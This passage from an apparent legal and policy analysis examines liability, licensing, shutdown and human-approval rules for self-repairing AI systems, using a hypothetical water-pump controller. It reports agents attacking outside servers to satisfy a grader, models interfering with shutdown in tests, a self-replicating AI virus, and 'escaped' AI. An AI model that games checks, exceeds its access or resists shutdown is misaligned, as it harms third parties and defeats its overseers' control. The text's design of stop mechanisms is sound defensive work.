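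This removes much of the many-hands problem for the householders, who do not have to work out which company made the decisive mistake. But the Directive protects only natural persons, and it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. The bakery cannot use it to recover the cost of its ovens, nor can the utility for the pumping station. Both would have to claim in contract or under national negligence law. When infrastructure fails, such losses may well exceed the damage to homes.

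### Foreseeability in US negligence law

If the same flood happened in a US town, the householders might sue for negligence. They would have to show that the firm or the utility failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage. US states also impose strict liability for some defective products, but courts have disagreed about whether software is a product.

Under Judge Learned Hand's well-known formula for reasonable care, a company should take a precaution if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. In a hypothetical case, testing a patch on a simulated pump costs $200, and skipping the test creates a one-in-10,000 chance of a $5 million flood. The expected loss is $500, so the firm should run the test. In a real case, P would be the hardest figure to estimate because no one has a long record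 of similar patches.

The firm could argue that nobody foresaw an agent removing a pressure limit while fixing a security flaw. Brensing (2026) argues more generally, in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, that it becomes harder to hold anyone responsible for a learning system as the system becomes less predictable and its decisions harder to reconstruct. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that careful people will often be unable to predict what their agents do, and that constant monitoring would cancel out the benefit of using the agents.

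The householders would argue more broadly that a system that rewrites live pump code without testing it will sometimes install a bad patch, and that a bad patch can cause a flood. They have the better argument, because US courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether the exact sequence of events was. Their case would be weaker if the controller had broken into another company's servers to recover a lost backup, because that is not an ordinary risk of running pumps.

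What counts as foreseeable also changes as evidence accumulates. OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute have now published accounts of agents that attacked outsiders when a task looked impossible. A company that gives a capable agent an impossible task in 2027 will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen such an attack than it would have in 2025. If a court still found the harm unforeseeable, the negligence claim would fail. Under the EU Directive, by contrast, a capacity for unexpected behaviour counts against the manufacturer.

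### A company with no members

A negligence claim also needs a defendant. Brensing describes two cases where there may not be one, using terms from researchers at Google DeepMind. An "escaped" AI acts beyond its owner's control, and an "orphan" AI no longer has a person responsible for it.

The US law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that ordinary company law could produce something similar. A limited liability company (LLC) is a legal person, so it can own property, make contracts and appear in court.

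1. A person forms an LLC and is its only member, or owner.
2. The member adopts an operating agreement, the private contract that governs the company.
3. The agreement commits the company to act as a particular software system decides.
4. The member withdraws, leaving a company that software controls and nobody owns.

As Brensing summarises the argument, the rules for forming an LLC do not expressly require human agency. Arbel and colleagues note that Delaware law, for example, requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons, but requires little more than the details of a registered office and agent to form an LLC.

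The weakest step in Bayern's argument is the withdrawal of the LLC's last member. LLC statutes commonly dissolve a company that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days. The argument works only if the operating agreement can override that rule, and legal scholars disagree about whether it can.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, takes the possibility seriously and wants legislatures to prevent it. LoPucki argues that such companies would help people commit crimes and evade responsibility, and might move to whichever jurisdiction regulated them least. Brensing replies that newer rules on disclosing a company's real owners, including the US Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, partly address this concern. *How to Count AIs* notes that the Treasury has exempted companies created in the United States from reporting, so Brensing's reply is now weak for those companies.

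Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws between 2022 and 2024 that deny legal personhood to AI, so software cannot own property or be sued in its own name in those states. But Bayern's argument does not depend on software being a legal person, because the company is the legal person and the software only makes its decisions. To prevent this arrangement, a legislature would have to require every LLC to have a human owner at all times, directly or through other companies. Brensing knows of no jurisdiction that has legislated specifically against companies formed by algorithms.

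A court could still seize the bank balance of a company without members or order its cloud provider to stop serving it. But the company might own too little to compensate an injured person in full, and it would have no members to pay the rest.

### Identifying which AI acted

Arbel and colleagues open with a hypothetical in which someone asks an AI assistant to speed up a slow home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the change.

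"Thin" identification connects an AI's action to a responsible person, which negligence law requires. "Thick" identification distinguishes one AI agent from another, so that the law can penalise the one that misbehaved. Arbel and colleagues think both are necessary, for the same reason that the law can punish a violent employee as well as an employer who failed to supervise, since often only the employee could have prevented the attack.

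Thick identification is especially difficult for a system that repairs itself. Arbel and colleagues compare such a system to the Ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one by one until none of the originals remain. After a year of patches, retraining and model swaps, the pump controller might share no software with the version that caused the flood. This would be a serious problem for a court that wanted to penalise the controller itself, but not for the householders, who are suing the firm.

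One proposed solution is an "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. An AI manager holds a secure digital key and can issue limited permissions to other AIs, for example to inspect network settings but not to spend money. Every action in the company's name needs a valid digital signature, which an investigator can trace to the permission, then to the company and its human owner. Whatever an AI does with those credentials counts as the company's act, so the company cannot blame a rogue subordinate. The company continues to exist even if every AI in it is replaced, just as an ordinary company does when its staff leave.

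Signed permissions would be useful even for the pump controller, which has obvious owners. If the controller had copied itself to a second server, the signatures would show which copy raised the pressure. They would also show whether the coding agent had permission to change the pressure limit, which would help the firm and the vendor divide the bill.

The case for thick identification is more speculative. AI agents need money and computing power to pursue their goals, and the A-corp would hold both. Arbel and colleagues therefore expect agents to avoid conduct that could cost the company damages, and to share control only with agents whose goals they share. They also expect badly run A-corps to run out of money and disappear. But a penalty influences an agent only if the agent understands it correctly. OpenAI's agents, for example, kept attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy a check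 their grader did not make. Bankruptcy would also come too late to prevent the harm if an A-corp's first serious mistake were a catastrophe.

These proposals may also leave injured people without full compensation. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, which would normally cap an owner's loss at the value of the investment. An owner could put $10,000 into an A-corp capable of causing a $5 million flood. Arbel and colleagues point to existing exceptions that let courts reach an owner's other assets, and would accept wider liability if experience showed a need for it. Brensing would place the AI's operating company under a holding company that people control and that bears ultimate liability. Injured people could then sue the holding company too, but it might not have enough money to pay them. The compulsory insurance that *Self-Sovereign Agent* suggests would address the shortfall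 more directly.

Arbel and colleagues do not expect voluntary adoption of A-corps to be enough. Owners who fear lawsuits have a reason to keep their agents anonymous, accident victims do not choose whose agent harms them, and a deceptive agent may present false credentials. They would eventually require any AI that acts in public to do so through a registered A-corp, and they expect agents outside the scheme to struggle to buy computing power. This difficulty would not stop the prototype virus Clark reports on, because it runs its models on the computers it breaks into.

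## Can software licences and terms of service restrict such systems?

Licences and terms of service restrict a self-maintaining system most effectively when a supplier can stop serving it. If a coding agent runs on OpenAI's or Anthropic's servers, the company can close the customer's account without going to court. The developer of a downloadable model cannot switch it off, and US courts may refuse to enforce its licence. Licence terms also tend to get lost as models pass from one developer to the next, so someone building a system from them may not know which terms apply.

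### Licences with and without limits on use

A permissive licence, such as Apache 2.0, BSD or the MIT licence on Ouroboros and Automaton, requires little more than keeping the licence text and copyright notices with the work. A copyleft licence, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), also requires anyone who distributes a modified version to offer it under the same licence without further restrictions. Neither kind limits what people may use the work for, so the engineering firm could put software under either licence in charge of a water utility's pumps.

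Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) limit how people may use a model. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) describes an online generator that puts ten mandatory clauses into every licence and offers 15 more. The most popular clauses forbid using the model to deceive others, break the law or spread malware. Users of the generator were least likely to choose clauses about activities that risk death or injury, though those clauses matter more for a pump controller than for a chatbot. Only about 650,000 of the 1.7 million models on Hugging Face had a licence. Of those, 12.1% had RAIL-type licences and 61.5% had open-source licences.

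Some companies write their own licences for their models. Meta's 2023 licence for Llama 2 barred anyone from using the model or its outputs to improve another large language model. A year later, the licence for Llama 3.1 dropped that ban but required the names of derived models to begin with "Llama", according to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024). Llama also comes with an acceptable use policy that lists prohibited uses.

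Popular models usually have no use policy. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a use policy for 21.2% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026, and a permissive licence on 61.4%.

### What current terms say about agents

OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, make the user responsible for an agent's actions and for "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing what the agent has done. They do not require a person to approve each action. This standard might allow the pump controller to restart a crashed process unattended, but a utility that let it rewrite pump code every night and never looked at the changes would probably fall short.

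Anthropic applies its general usage policy to agents, and *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* gives surveillance as one example of a forbidden use. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) cited the new risks of agents in adding a section on breaking into computers, networks and infrastructure. A newer version took effect on 12 November 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*, an automated summary from a service that tracks companies' terms, this version requires a qualified person to review AI recommendations in high-risk areas, including physical action. If that covers commands to a pump, it is much stricter than OpenAI's rule. But no person had checked the summary, so it is weak evidence of the exact wording.

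OpenAI's *Service terms* do not mention self-replication, but their rules on downloaded software limit it indirectly. A customer may copy the software only onto systems that the customer manages, may not modify it, and must delete every copy when the agreement ends. If the utility is the customer, the terms allow repair (e), copying the controller to a second server, as long as the utility manages that server. They prohibit repair (b), patching a security flaw, if the patch alters the vendor's own program, unless an open-source licence covers that part. The duty to delete is harder to meet if the system makes its own backups, because the customer has to find them all.

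Rules on outputs could affect repair (c), in which the controller retrains its fault detector, if the training uses realistic fault examples generated by the coding agent. OpenAI's *Business terms* forbid customers from using outputs to develop AI models that "compete with our products and services", though its services agreement allows some exceptions. A detector of leaking pumps does not meaningfully compete with ChatGPT. ConductAtlas describes Anthropic's rule in one place as a ban on training competing models without permission and in another as a ban on training any other model. On the broader reading, the utility would need Anthropic's permission to train the detector.

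A controller that changes supplier also changes the rules it runs under. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in November 2025 and found that they varied substantially in strictness and specificity.

### Combining the pump controller's licences

Suppose the firm built the controller from parts with the following terms.

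| Component | Terms | Main condition | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | RAIL | Respect the use restrictions and pass them on | Anyone who copies the model, if copyright protects it; otherwise only those who agreed |
| Sensor software | GPL | Share the source code of any version distributed, and add no restrictions | Anyone who distributes it |
| Coding agent | Vendor's service terms | Oversee the agent and do not build rival models from its outputs | The account holder |
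| Cloud account | Provider's usage policy | Do not use the servers for prohibited activities | The account holder |

The first two rows conflict because RAIL requires the firm to pass on restrictions and the GPL forbids it to add any. If the firm merged the model and the sensor software into a single work and sold it, it could not comply with both. It can probably avoid the problem by keeping them as separate programs that exchange data. But the boundary between separate and combined works is uncertain. Chae and colleagues point out that a work derived from a model might include a fine-tuned version, the model's outputs or a system of several models working together.

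A different conflict can arise within one component. Alibaba releases most of its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the 500 models Chae and colleagues studied, under the Apache 2.0 licence. It has also published a Qwen usage policy, but neither the licence nor the models' documentation mentions it. The licence grants broad rights to use the work, sets out all the conditions for redistribution and does not require users to accept anything. Chae and colleagues argue that this rules out further limits on use. If the firm chose a Qwen model, Alibaba's policy would probably not bind it.

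The controller can also add code that carries new licence terms by itself. OpenAI warns customers that code from its tools "may be subject to third party licenses". If the coding agent reproduced GPL code in a patch, the utility could normally keep running that patch on its own server without publishing anything, because the GPL's main duties arise when code is distributed. But if the firm sent the patch to its other customers, it would have to offer them the source code, even though nobody at the firm had decided to take on that duty.

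It is less clear who agrees to the terms when the controller replaces its own model and clicks "accept" on the download page. The controller cannot be a party to a contract, so a court would probably treat the click as the act of whichever company, the firm or the utility, authorised it to download models. The two companies could settle this in their own contract, and the firm could limit the controller to models whose terms the firm had already accepted.

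### How often restrictions disappear

Checking those terms is difficult because a model's licence label often omits restrictions from further up the supply chain. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset to a model trained on it to an application that uses the model. They identified the datasets from the models' descriptions on Hugging Face, searched the code-hosting site GitHub for programs that load the models, and compared the licence labels at each step.

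In 62.3% of chains from dataset to model to application, at least one item had no declared licence. Where every licence was known, machine-learning licences, such as RAIL and Llama's, were kept in 55.8% of steps from dataset to model but only 4.2% of steps from model to application. Permissive licences were kept through the whole chain 95.1% of the time. StarCoder, a code-writing model, has a licence that restricts how it can be used. Of the 321 applications that used StarCoder and had a known licence, 314 did not keep that type of licence.

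The 4.2% figure is good evidence that the next developer will rarely learn about restrictions on the model from an application's label, but much weaker evidence that developers break the law. The researchers found applications by looking for code that loads a model, and such code often downloads the model only when it runs, so an MIT label on the application may describe only the developer's own code. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, note that machine-learning licences commonly let an application have a different licence if it includes the model's original terms. Their 2025 audit, which used a different sample and method, put the survival rate at 0.4%. To trace datasets, both audits relied on models whose developers disclose their training data, and in the 2026 study only 7.1% of Hugging Face models had this disclosure.

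Datasets and models with permissive labels often lack the licence text itself. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, assembled 124,278 supply chains and examined the 28,724 in which every item had an MIT, Apache or BSD label. They scanned the files for the licence text and copyright notices that these licences require people to pass on. The licence text was missing from 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models. Even where a model had complete notices, only 5.75% of applications preserved them. A developer who labelled a model "MIT" would have a weak case against someone who relied on the label, but the label does not protect that person against claims by the owner of the underlying data.

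Two other studies report that about half of what they examined had a problem, but they counted very different things.

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Supply Chain Galaxy*, applied eight automated rules to 908,449 models on Hugging Face and flagged 55.46% of them for possible licence problems. A missing or inconsistent licence tag was enough to flag a model, so the figure includes poor record-keeping as well as real conflicts. The licence differed from the original model's in 8.05% of cases where developers fine-tuned a model (trained it further). Developers gave no licence for 56.67% of adapters, which are small add-ons that adjust a larger model. Han and colleagues present their results as indications of risk, not legal findings.

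In *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 12,180 software projects, the 3,988 language models they depend on and 708 datasets. They reduced each licence to a list of things a user can, cannot or must do, and counted a conflict whenever a component's licence was more permissive than that of something it was built on. By this test, 52% of supply chains contained at least one conflict. The test is strict, since one of the most common conflicts it found was between MIT and Apache 2.0, which developers routinely combine by keeping both sets of notices. The researchers reported 60 conflicts to the projects concerned, and developers had confirmed 11 at the time of writing. AI may not be unusual in this respect, since an earlier study they cite found incompatible licences in 72.91% of 1,846 ordinary GitHub projects.

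These results make repair (d), replacing the pump controller's underlying model, risky to automate. A controller that accepted any model labelled "Apache 2.0" could install one whose base model has restrictions that the label omits. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that detects licence conflicts with an F1 score of 87% (F1 accounts for both missed conflicts and false alarms). The agent does better than earlier tools but still makes many errors. A short list of models that a lawyer has checked would be safer, and the firm may need one anyway to plan for model swaps under the EU AI Act.

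### Are the terms enforceable?

Software licences ordinarily rely on copyright. Copying a protected work without permission is unlawful, so the owner can set conditions for permission and sue for infringement if someone breaks them. Henderson and Lemley, a computer scientist at Princeton and a law professor at Stanford, argue that licences for AI models probably lack this basis because nobody owns a copyright in the weights or the outputs.

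US copyright law requires a human author, and although people choose the training data and methods, an automated process sets a model's billions of individual weights. The law also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and the weights function as a procedure for turning an input into an output. Courts do protect object code, the ones and zeros of an ordinary program, even though no person can read it, and a model developer could argue that weights are similar. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code translates something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. Copyright probably does protect the software that runs a model, but users can easily switch to another program that does the same job.

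The case against copyright in outputs is stronger. The US Copyright Office does not register material that a machine produced without creative input from a person, and it regards most prompts as instructions, much like those a customer gives an artist. Several AI companies also assign any rights they have in the outputs to their users.

Without copyright, a developer has to rely on contract law, which is state law. Under a doctrine called preemption, federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name. Courts disagree about how far this doctrine applies to contracts. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court upheld a licence on a database that copyright did not protect, reasoning that a contract affects only the people who agree to it. Many courts have followed that decision. In 2022, another appeals court rejected a claim by the lyrics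 website Genius that Google had breached the site's terms by copying transcriptions, because the claim was in substance about copying. In 2024, a federal judge in California rejected a similar claim by X against Bright Data, a company that had collected public posts. He objected to a "massive regime of adhesive terms", meaning standard terms that users cannot negotiate, which he distinguished from a contract between two sophisticated companies.

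A contract term that forbids a model to copy itself or change its own weights closely resembles a copyright claim, because the rights to copy and adapt a work are central to copyright. If copyright does not protect the weights, such a term is vulnerable to preemption. A term that requires a person to supervise the system is less vulnerable, because it governs how people use the model. A developer might protect a ban on self-replication from preemption by tying it to a specific danger, such as copying onto computers without their owners' permission.

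Contract law provides several arguments against Henderson and Lemley's position. Online contracts are easy to form, and most US courts enforce terms that a user had reasonable notice of. Anyone who downloads Llama from Meta's official site has to click to accept its licence. *ProCD* is still good law in much of the country, and a court may decide that a rule against impersonation or malware protects the public and has little to do with copying. Henderson and Lemley accept that some terms may bind users who agreed to them, especially narrow rules on responsible use. They think bans on building competing models are the least likely to be enforceable, partly because they restrict competition.

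These replies are fairly strong against the engineering firm, a known company that clicked "accept" or negotiated a contract. They are weak against somebody who downloaded the same model from a third party that had removed the terms, because a contract does not bind someone who never agreed to it. Even against the firm, a developer would have to show what it had lost, and that loss is hard to value when a pump controller has run unsupervised and nothing has gone wrong.

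### Closing an account or suing a user

A supplier that hosts the model can avoid most of these difficulties by refusing service. ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic may warn users or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access when it suspects a violation. OpenAI used a similar power in 2024 against a developer whose chatbot imitated the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips. To notice violations, however, the supplier has to monitor what customers do, which sometimes reduces their privacy.

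Closing the account would stop the pump controller's coding agent but not the controller, because the open-weight model would keep running on the utility's server. Repair (d) shows that the controller can replace a lost component. It might sign up with another vendor within minutes, or open a new account with the same one. ConductAtlas' page refers to a clause against evading a ban through other accounts, so Anthropic could presumably close the second account too. A cut-off during a repair could also leave the pumps with an incomplete patch.

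The developer of a downloaded model must take many more steps to enforce its terms. It must detect the misuse, identify the user, prove that the user agreed to the terms, defeat the preemption argument and show a loss. McDuff and colleagues describe tools for detecting violations as "severely lacking", since software that finds licensed code cannot detect how people use that code. When Llama's weights spread online in 2023, Meta sent takedown notices to sites that hosted copies, but gave up as the copies multiplied and people contested the notices.

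As of late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce rules on responsible use. The terms of the image generator Stable Diffusion should have prevented people from making sexual images of others without consent, but many people made them anyway. The San Francisco City Attorney, relying on a state statute, sued the operators of websites that offered to make such images. AI companies may also be reluctant to sue over their terms, because many collected training data from websites whose terms forbade it. A ruling that strengthened terms of use could help others sue them.

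Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislatures should decide which uses of AI to forbid. California's AI Transparency Act combines statute and licence. It requires developers of generative AI to include a hidden disclosure in their systems' output, and to require by contract that licensees keep this function working. A developer that learns a licensee has removed the function must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. A self-modifying system could remove the function in a routine patch without anyone intending it. Because the statute itself forbids use after revocation, a court would not have to decide whether copyright protects the weights.

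## What do shutdown and human-approval rules require of a system that restores itself?

A self-maintaining system can recover from crashes and still be easy to switch off if its repair process cannot alter the stop mechanism. From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to have a working stop mechanism. A US bill would let the government order the largest AI companies to shut a model down, but Congress has not passed it. Rules that require a person to approve risky actions help only if that person reads what they approve, and these rules are mostly guidance so far.

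### Why a stop can look like a fault

Suppose a utility engineer suspects that the pump controller has installed a bad patch, and ends its main process. That process normally sends the monitoring software a signal every ten seconds. When the signals stop, the software restarts the process, which is repair (a). The engineer then shuts down the server, and the controller starts a copy of itself on a second server, which is repair (e).

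A controller can restart a process that an engineer deliberately stopped, even if it has no aim of its own. Its job is to restore service, and a missing signal looks the same whether the process crashed or someone ended it. Better fault detection would not help, because the only difference is what the engineer intended. Someone has to record that intention where the repair process will read it.

Ordinary server software can already restart itself and still let an administrator shut it down. On most Linux servers, a program called systemd can restart a service that crashes, but leaves it off if an administrator used systemd to stop it. Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines, keeps a set number of copies of a program running. If an administrator deletes one copy, Kubernetes starts another, so stopping the program for good requires setting the number to zero.

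The pump controller needs stronger protection because it can rewrite its own code. A sensible design would have four parts:

1. Only named people can change the stop setting. The repair process checks it before every repair but cannot edit it.
2. The code that checks the setting sits outside the files the coding agent may edit. Otherwise, a routine patch could remove the check by accident.
3. A separate supervising program controls the power to start processes, rent servers and open accounts, and withholds it when the setting is "off".
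4. Every copy of the controller needs a short-lived permission to run, which the supervising program renews.

If each permission lasts ten minutes, withholding renewal stops every copy within ten minutes, including copies that nobody remembers. But a network failure that prevents renewal also stops every copy within ten minutes, and the utility bought the controller to keep working through such failures. A longer permission lets the controller work through longer outages but delays a stop by the same amount.

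Researchers have found that some models interfere with shutdown in tests, which is another reason to rely on permissions and not only on instructions.

### Articles 14 and 15 of the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the Act's rule on human oversight, requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to monitor it, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The provider can build in oversight measures, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a controller that runs unattended at night needs more extensive measures than one with an engineer beside it.

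The European Commission's *Article 15* requires the same system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people interact with it. The system must also resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use or performance.

The engineering firm would find little support in the wording for arguing that a controller that restarts after every interruption is simply resilient, because a deliberate stop by the utility's engineer is not a fault and the engineer is not an unauthorised third party. The Act's recitals also favour the engineer. Under *Recital 73* (Mishcon de Reya), a system should, where appropriate, have "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself" and should respond to its operator. *Recital 75* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists mechanisms for safely interrupting operation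 among the ways to make a system robust.

The firm can therefore meet both articles. One practical problem is that an engineer could press the button by mistake, which is arguably an error of the kind Article 15 covers. The controller could reasonably prompt for confirmation, but it could not override the engineer, because Article 14 protects a decision not to use the system "in any particular situation".

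A stop button also gives attackers a way to shut down a waterworks. Requiring a login keeps outsiders away, but it may lock out the engineer during an outage. A physical switch at the pumping station avoids that problem, but somebody has to drive there to use it, so the utility probably needs both.

The hardest part is making sure the system stops in a safe state. If the pumps stopped along with the controller, hospitals and fire hydrants could lose water, and dirty groundwater could seep into the pipes as the pressure fell. If the pumps kept running at their last setting, a tank might overflow. Stopping the controller should therefore switch the pumps to a simpler control, such as a switch that responds to the water level. Under Article 15, robustness may include "backup or fail-safe plans", so the same equipment could help the firm comply with both articles.

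Technical standards should eventually give more detail. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, said in a non-binding guide written before the 2026 Omnibus passed that the European standard on accuracy and robustness was still in development. Gardhouse and colleagues expected the standards for high-risk systems in the last quarter of 2026.

Gardhouse and colleagues also point out that the Act makes the provider design oversight measures but barely obliges the deployer to carry them out. A deployer must assign competent people, follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and suspend it if certain risks appear. They doubt that the duty to follow instructions extends to setting up complex oversight arrangements. A simple instruction would be easier to enforce. If the provider's manual required an engineer on call who could reach the stop control within 15 minutes, a utility with nobody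 on call would clearly be ignoring it.

### Do stop buttons assume too much?

Gardhouse and colleagues criticize shutdown and rollback more broadly as ways to control AI agents. A kill switch triggered by certain events works only if somebody can specify those events in advance, which is often impossible for an agent in a new situation. A rollback needs a known safe state to return to, and an agent may already have done something irreversible. They add that agents can act faster than people can follow, especially when several work together.

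The objection about triggers is weaker for a manual button, since the engineer can respond to something nobody predicted. But the engineer has to notice the problem in time, and at two in the morning a bad patch could burst a water main before anyone looked at a screen. The controller therefore also needs an automatic trigger.

The firm can set that trigger without anticipating what the coding agent will write. It can choose a maximum pressure and have an independent device cut in whenever the pumps exceed it, whatever the cause. This works because a pump can do harm in only a few ways, most of which engineers can measure. The device would miss a slow leak at pressures below the maximum. It would be much less useful for a general-purpose agent with an internet connection, which might deceive a stranger or break into another company's server without changing any gauge reading. The criticism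 is therefore strong for general agents and fairly weak for the controller's effect on the pumps, but it becomes stronger if the controller can open accounts and rent servers.

Rollback has problems even when the damage is reversible. Restoring last week's version of the controller also restores the security flaw that this week's patch closed. If last week's version relied on a hosted model that the vendor has since withdrawn, it may not run. The firm could keep a version that needs no outside service and test it regularly.

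The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for model developers that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, recognises loss of control as a systemic risk. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, it does not discuss model-level emergency stops. The engineering firm therefore has to design the stop with limited information about the model.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The US proposal targets the companies that run the largest models. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. In Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argues that no current law guarantees that AI companies can shut down their most powerful systems.

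Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a company would be covered if it:

- operates an AI system whose development took more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices, or a system that incorporates one;
- offers that technology to others through a hosted service or similar means; and
- earned at least $500 million from it, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year.

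Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would have to issue rules for covered companies. The rules would require them to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend risky accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) also describes the ability to slow a model down as a requirement, but the bill's text only directs the Secretary to consider requiring graduated measures, such as throttling a model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving its users to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure, which would matter to a water utility.

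The power to order a shutdown is narrower than the duty to be capable of one. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and must determine that a "covered incident" has already occurred. Such incidents include:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
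- a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions without permission.

The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department must then verify compliance. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

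Ordinary violations could cost up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day. A company that corrects a trivial violation or a technical defect within 30 days of discovering it would not count as having broken the law.

A company that hosts its own model could probably meet the duty to have a way to stop it fairly easily, since it controls the servers. The bill's power to give orders and check compliance would add more than that duty. The bill would add little for a model that people have already downloaded. Reporting may also be slow, since a company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, which is a long time if the system can copy itself.

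The engineering firm would almost certainly fall below the revenue threshold. The bill could still affect the pump controller if it covered the coding agent's vendor. An order to that vendor could cut off the agent, and the controller might treat the loss as a fault and switch to another company's model. The switch would not obviously count as interference, because the vendor's model would remain off. A government would need some power over the firm or the utility to stop the whole controller.

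The bill may not cover the breach that prompted it. Incidents count only if they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The department could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left theirs. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and an unreleased model is not yet offered to anyone. To cover such cases, Congress could limit the exclusion to conduct that stays inside the test.

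The bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on 18 November, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends.

US export controls have already caused one shutdown. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used them to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, Roll Call reports. Any system that depended on those models lost a component until the company restored access.

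### Which actions need a person's approval?

Approval rules apply before a system acts, unlike a stop, which applies during or after the action. The AI Act has no general list of actions that need approval. Its most specific rule covers remote biometric identification. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement. For other high-risk systems, a person must be able to intervene but need not approve each decision.

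Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has published more detailed advice. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. The government launched the framework in January and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is guidance, which Conventus Law describes as an addition to Singapore's existing non-binding instruments.

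IMDA describes four levels of human involvement, which would suit different repairs to the pump controller.

| Level | What the person does | Repair that might fit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action | (d) Swap the underlying model |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps and can take over at any time | (b) Patch a flaw, if the patch affects pressure limits |
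| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps or failures | (c) Retrain the fault detector; (e) copy to a second server |
| Agent operates, human observes | Audits the work afterwards | (a) Restart a crashed process |

The matching is debatable, especially for repair (b), because somebody has to judge whether a patch affects pressure limits before deciding who should see it. If the coding agent makes that judgment, it effectively chooses its own level of supervision. A safer rule would depend on which files the patch changes, which a simple program can check.

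IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow is impractical at scale. For example, if the controller proposed 40 patches a night and each took 15 minutes to review, one engineer would need ten hours. At Hope's rate of nearly seven changes a day, the reviews would take under two hours.

On 8 May 2026, China's cyberspace, economic planning and industry regulators issued a joint policy document on agents, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates. It calls for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions that an agent may make alone. It also says users should keep the right to know about an agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to determine the permitted uses and apply measures such as filing requirements,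 testing and product recalls.

The document does not specify which decisions belong in each category, so a Chinese water utility could not use it to determine whether its controller could swap models overnight. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) calls it a set of high-level opinions, and Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) describes it as guidelines. More detail may follow. Zhao's *China's new AI rules* describes three regulatory developments in July 2026, one of them on agents, as part of a shift from broad principles to more operational rules.

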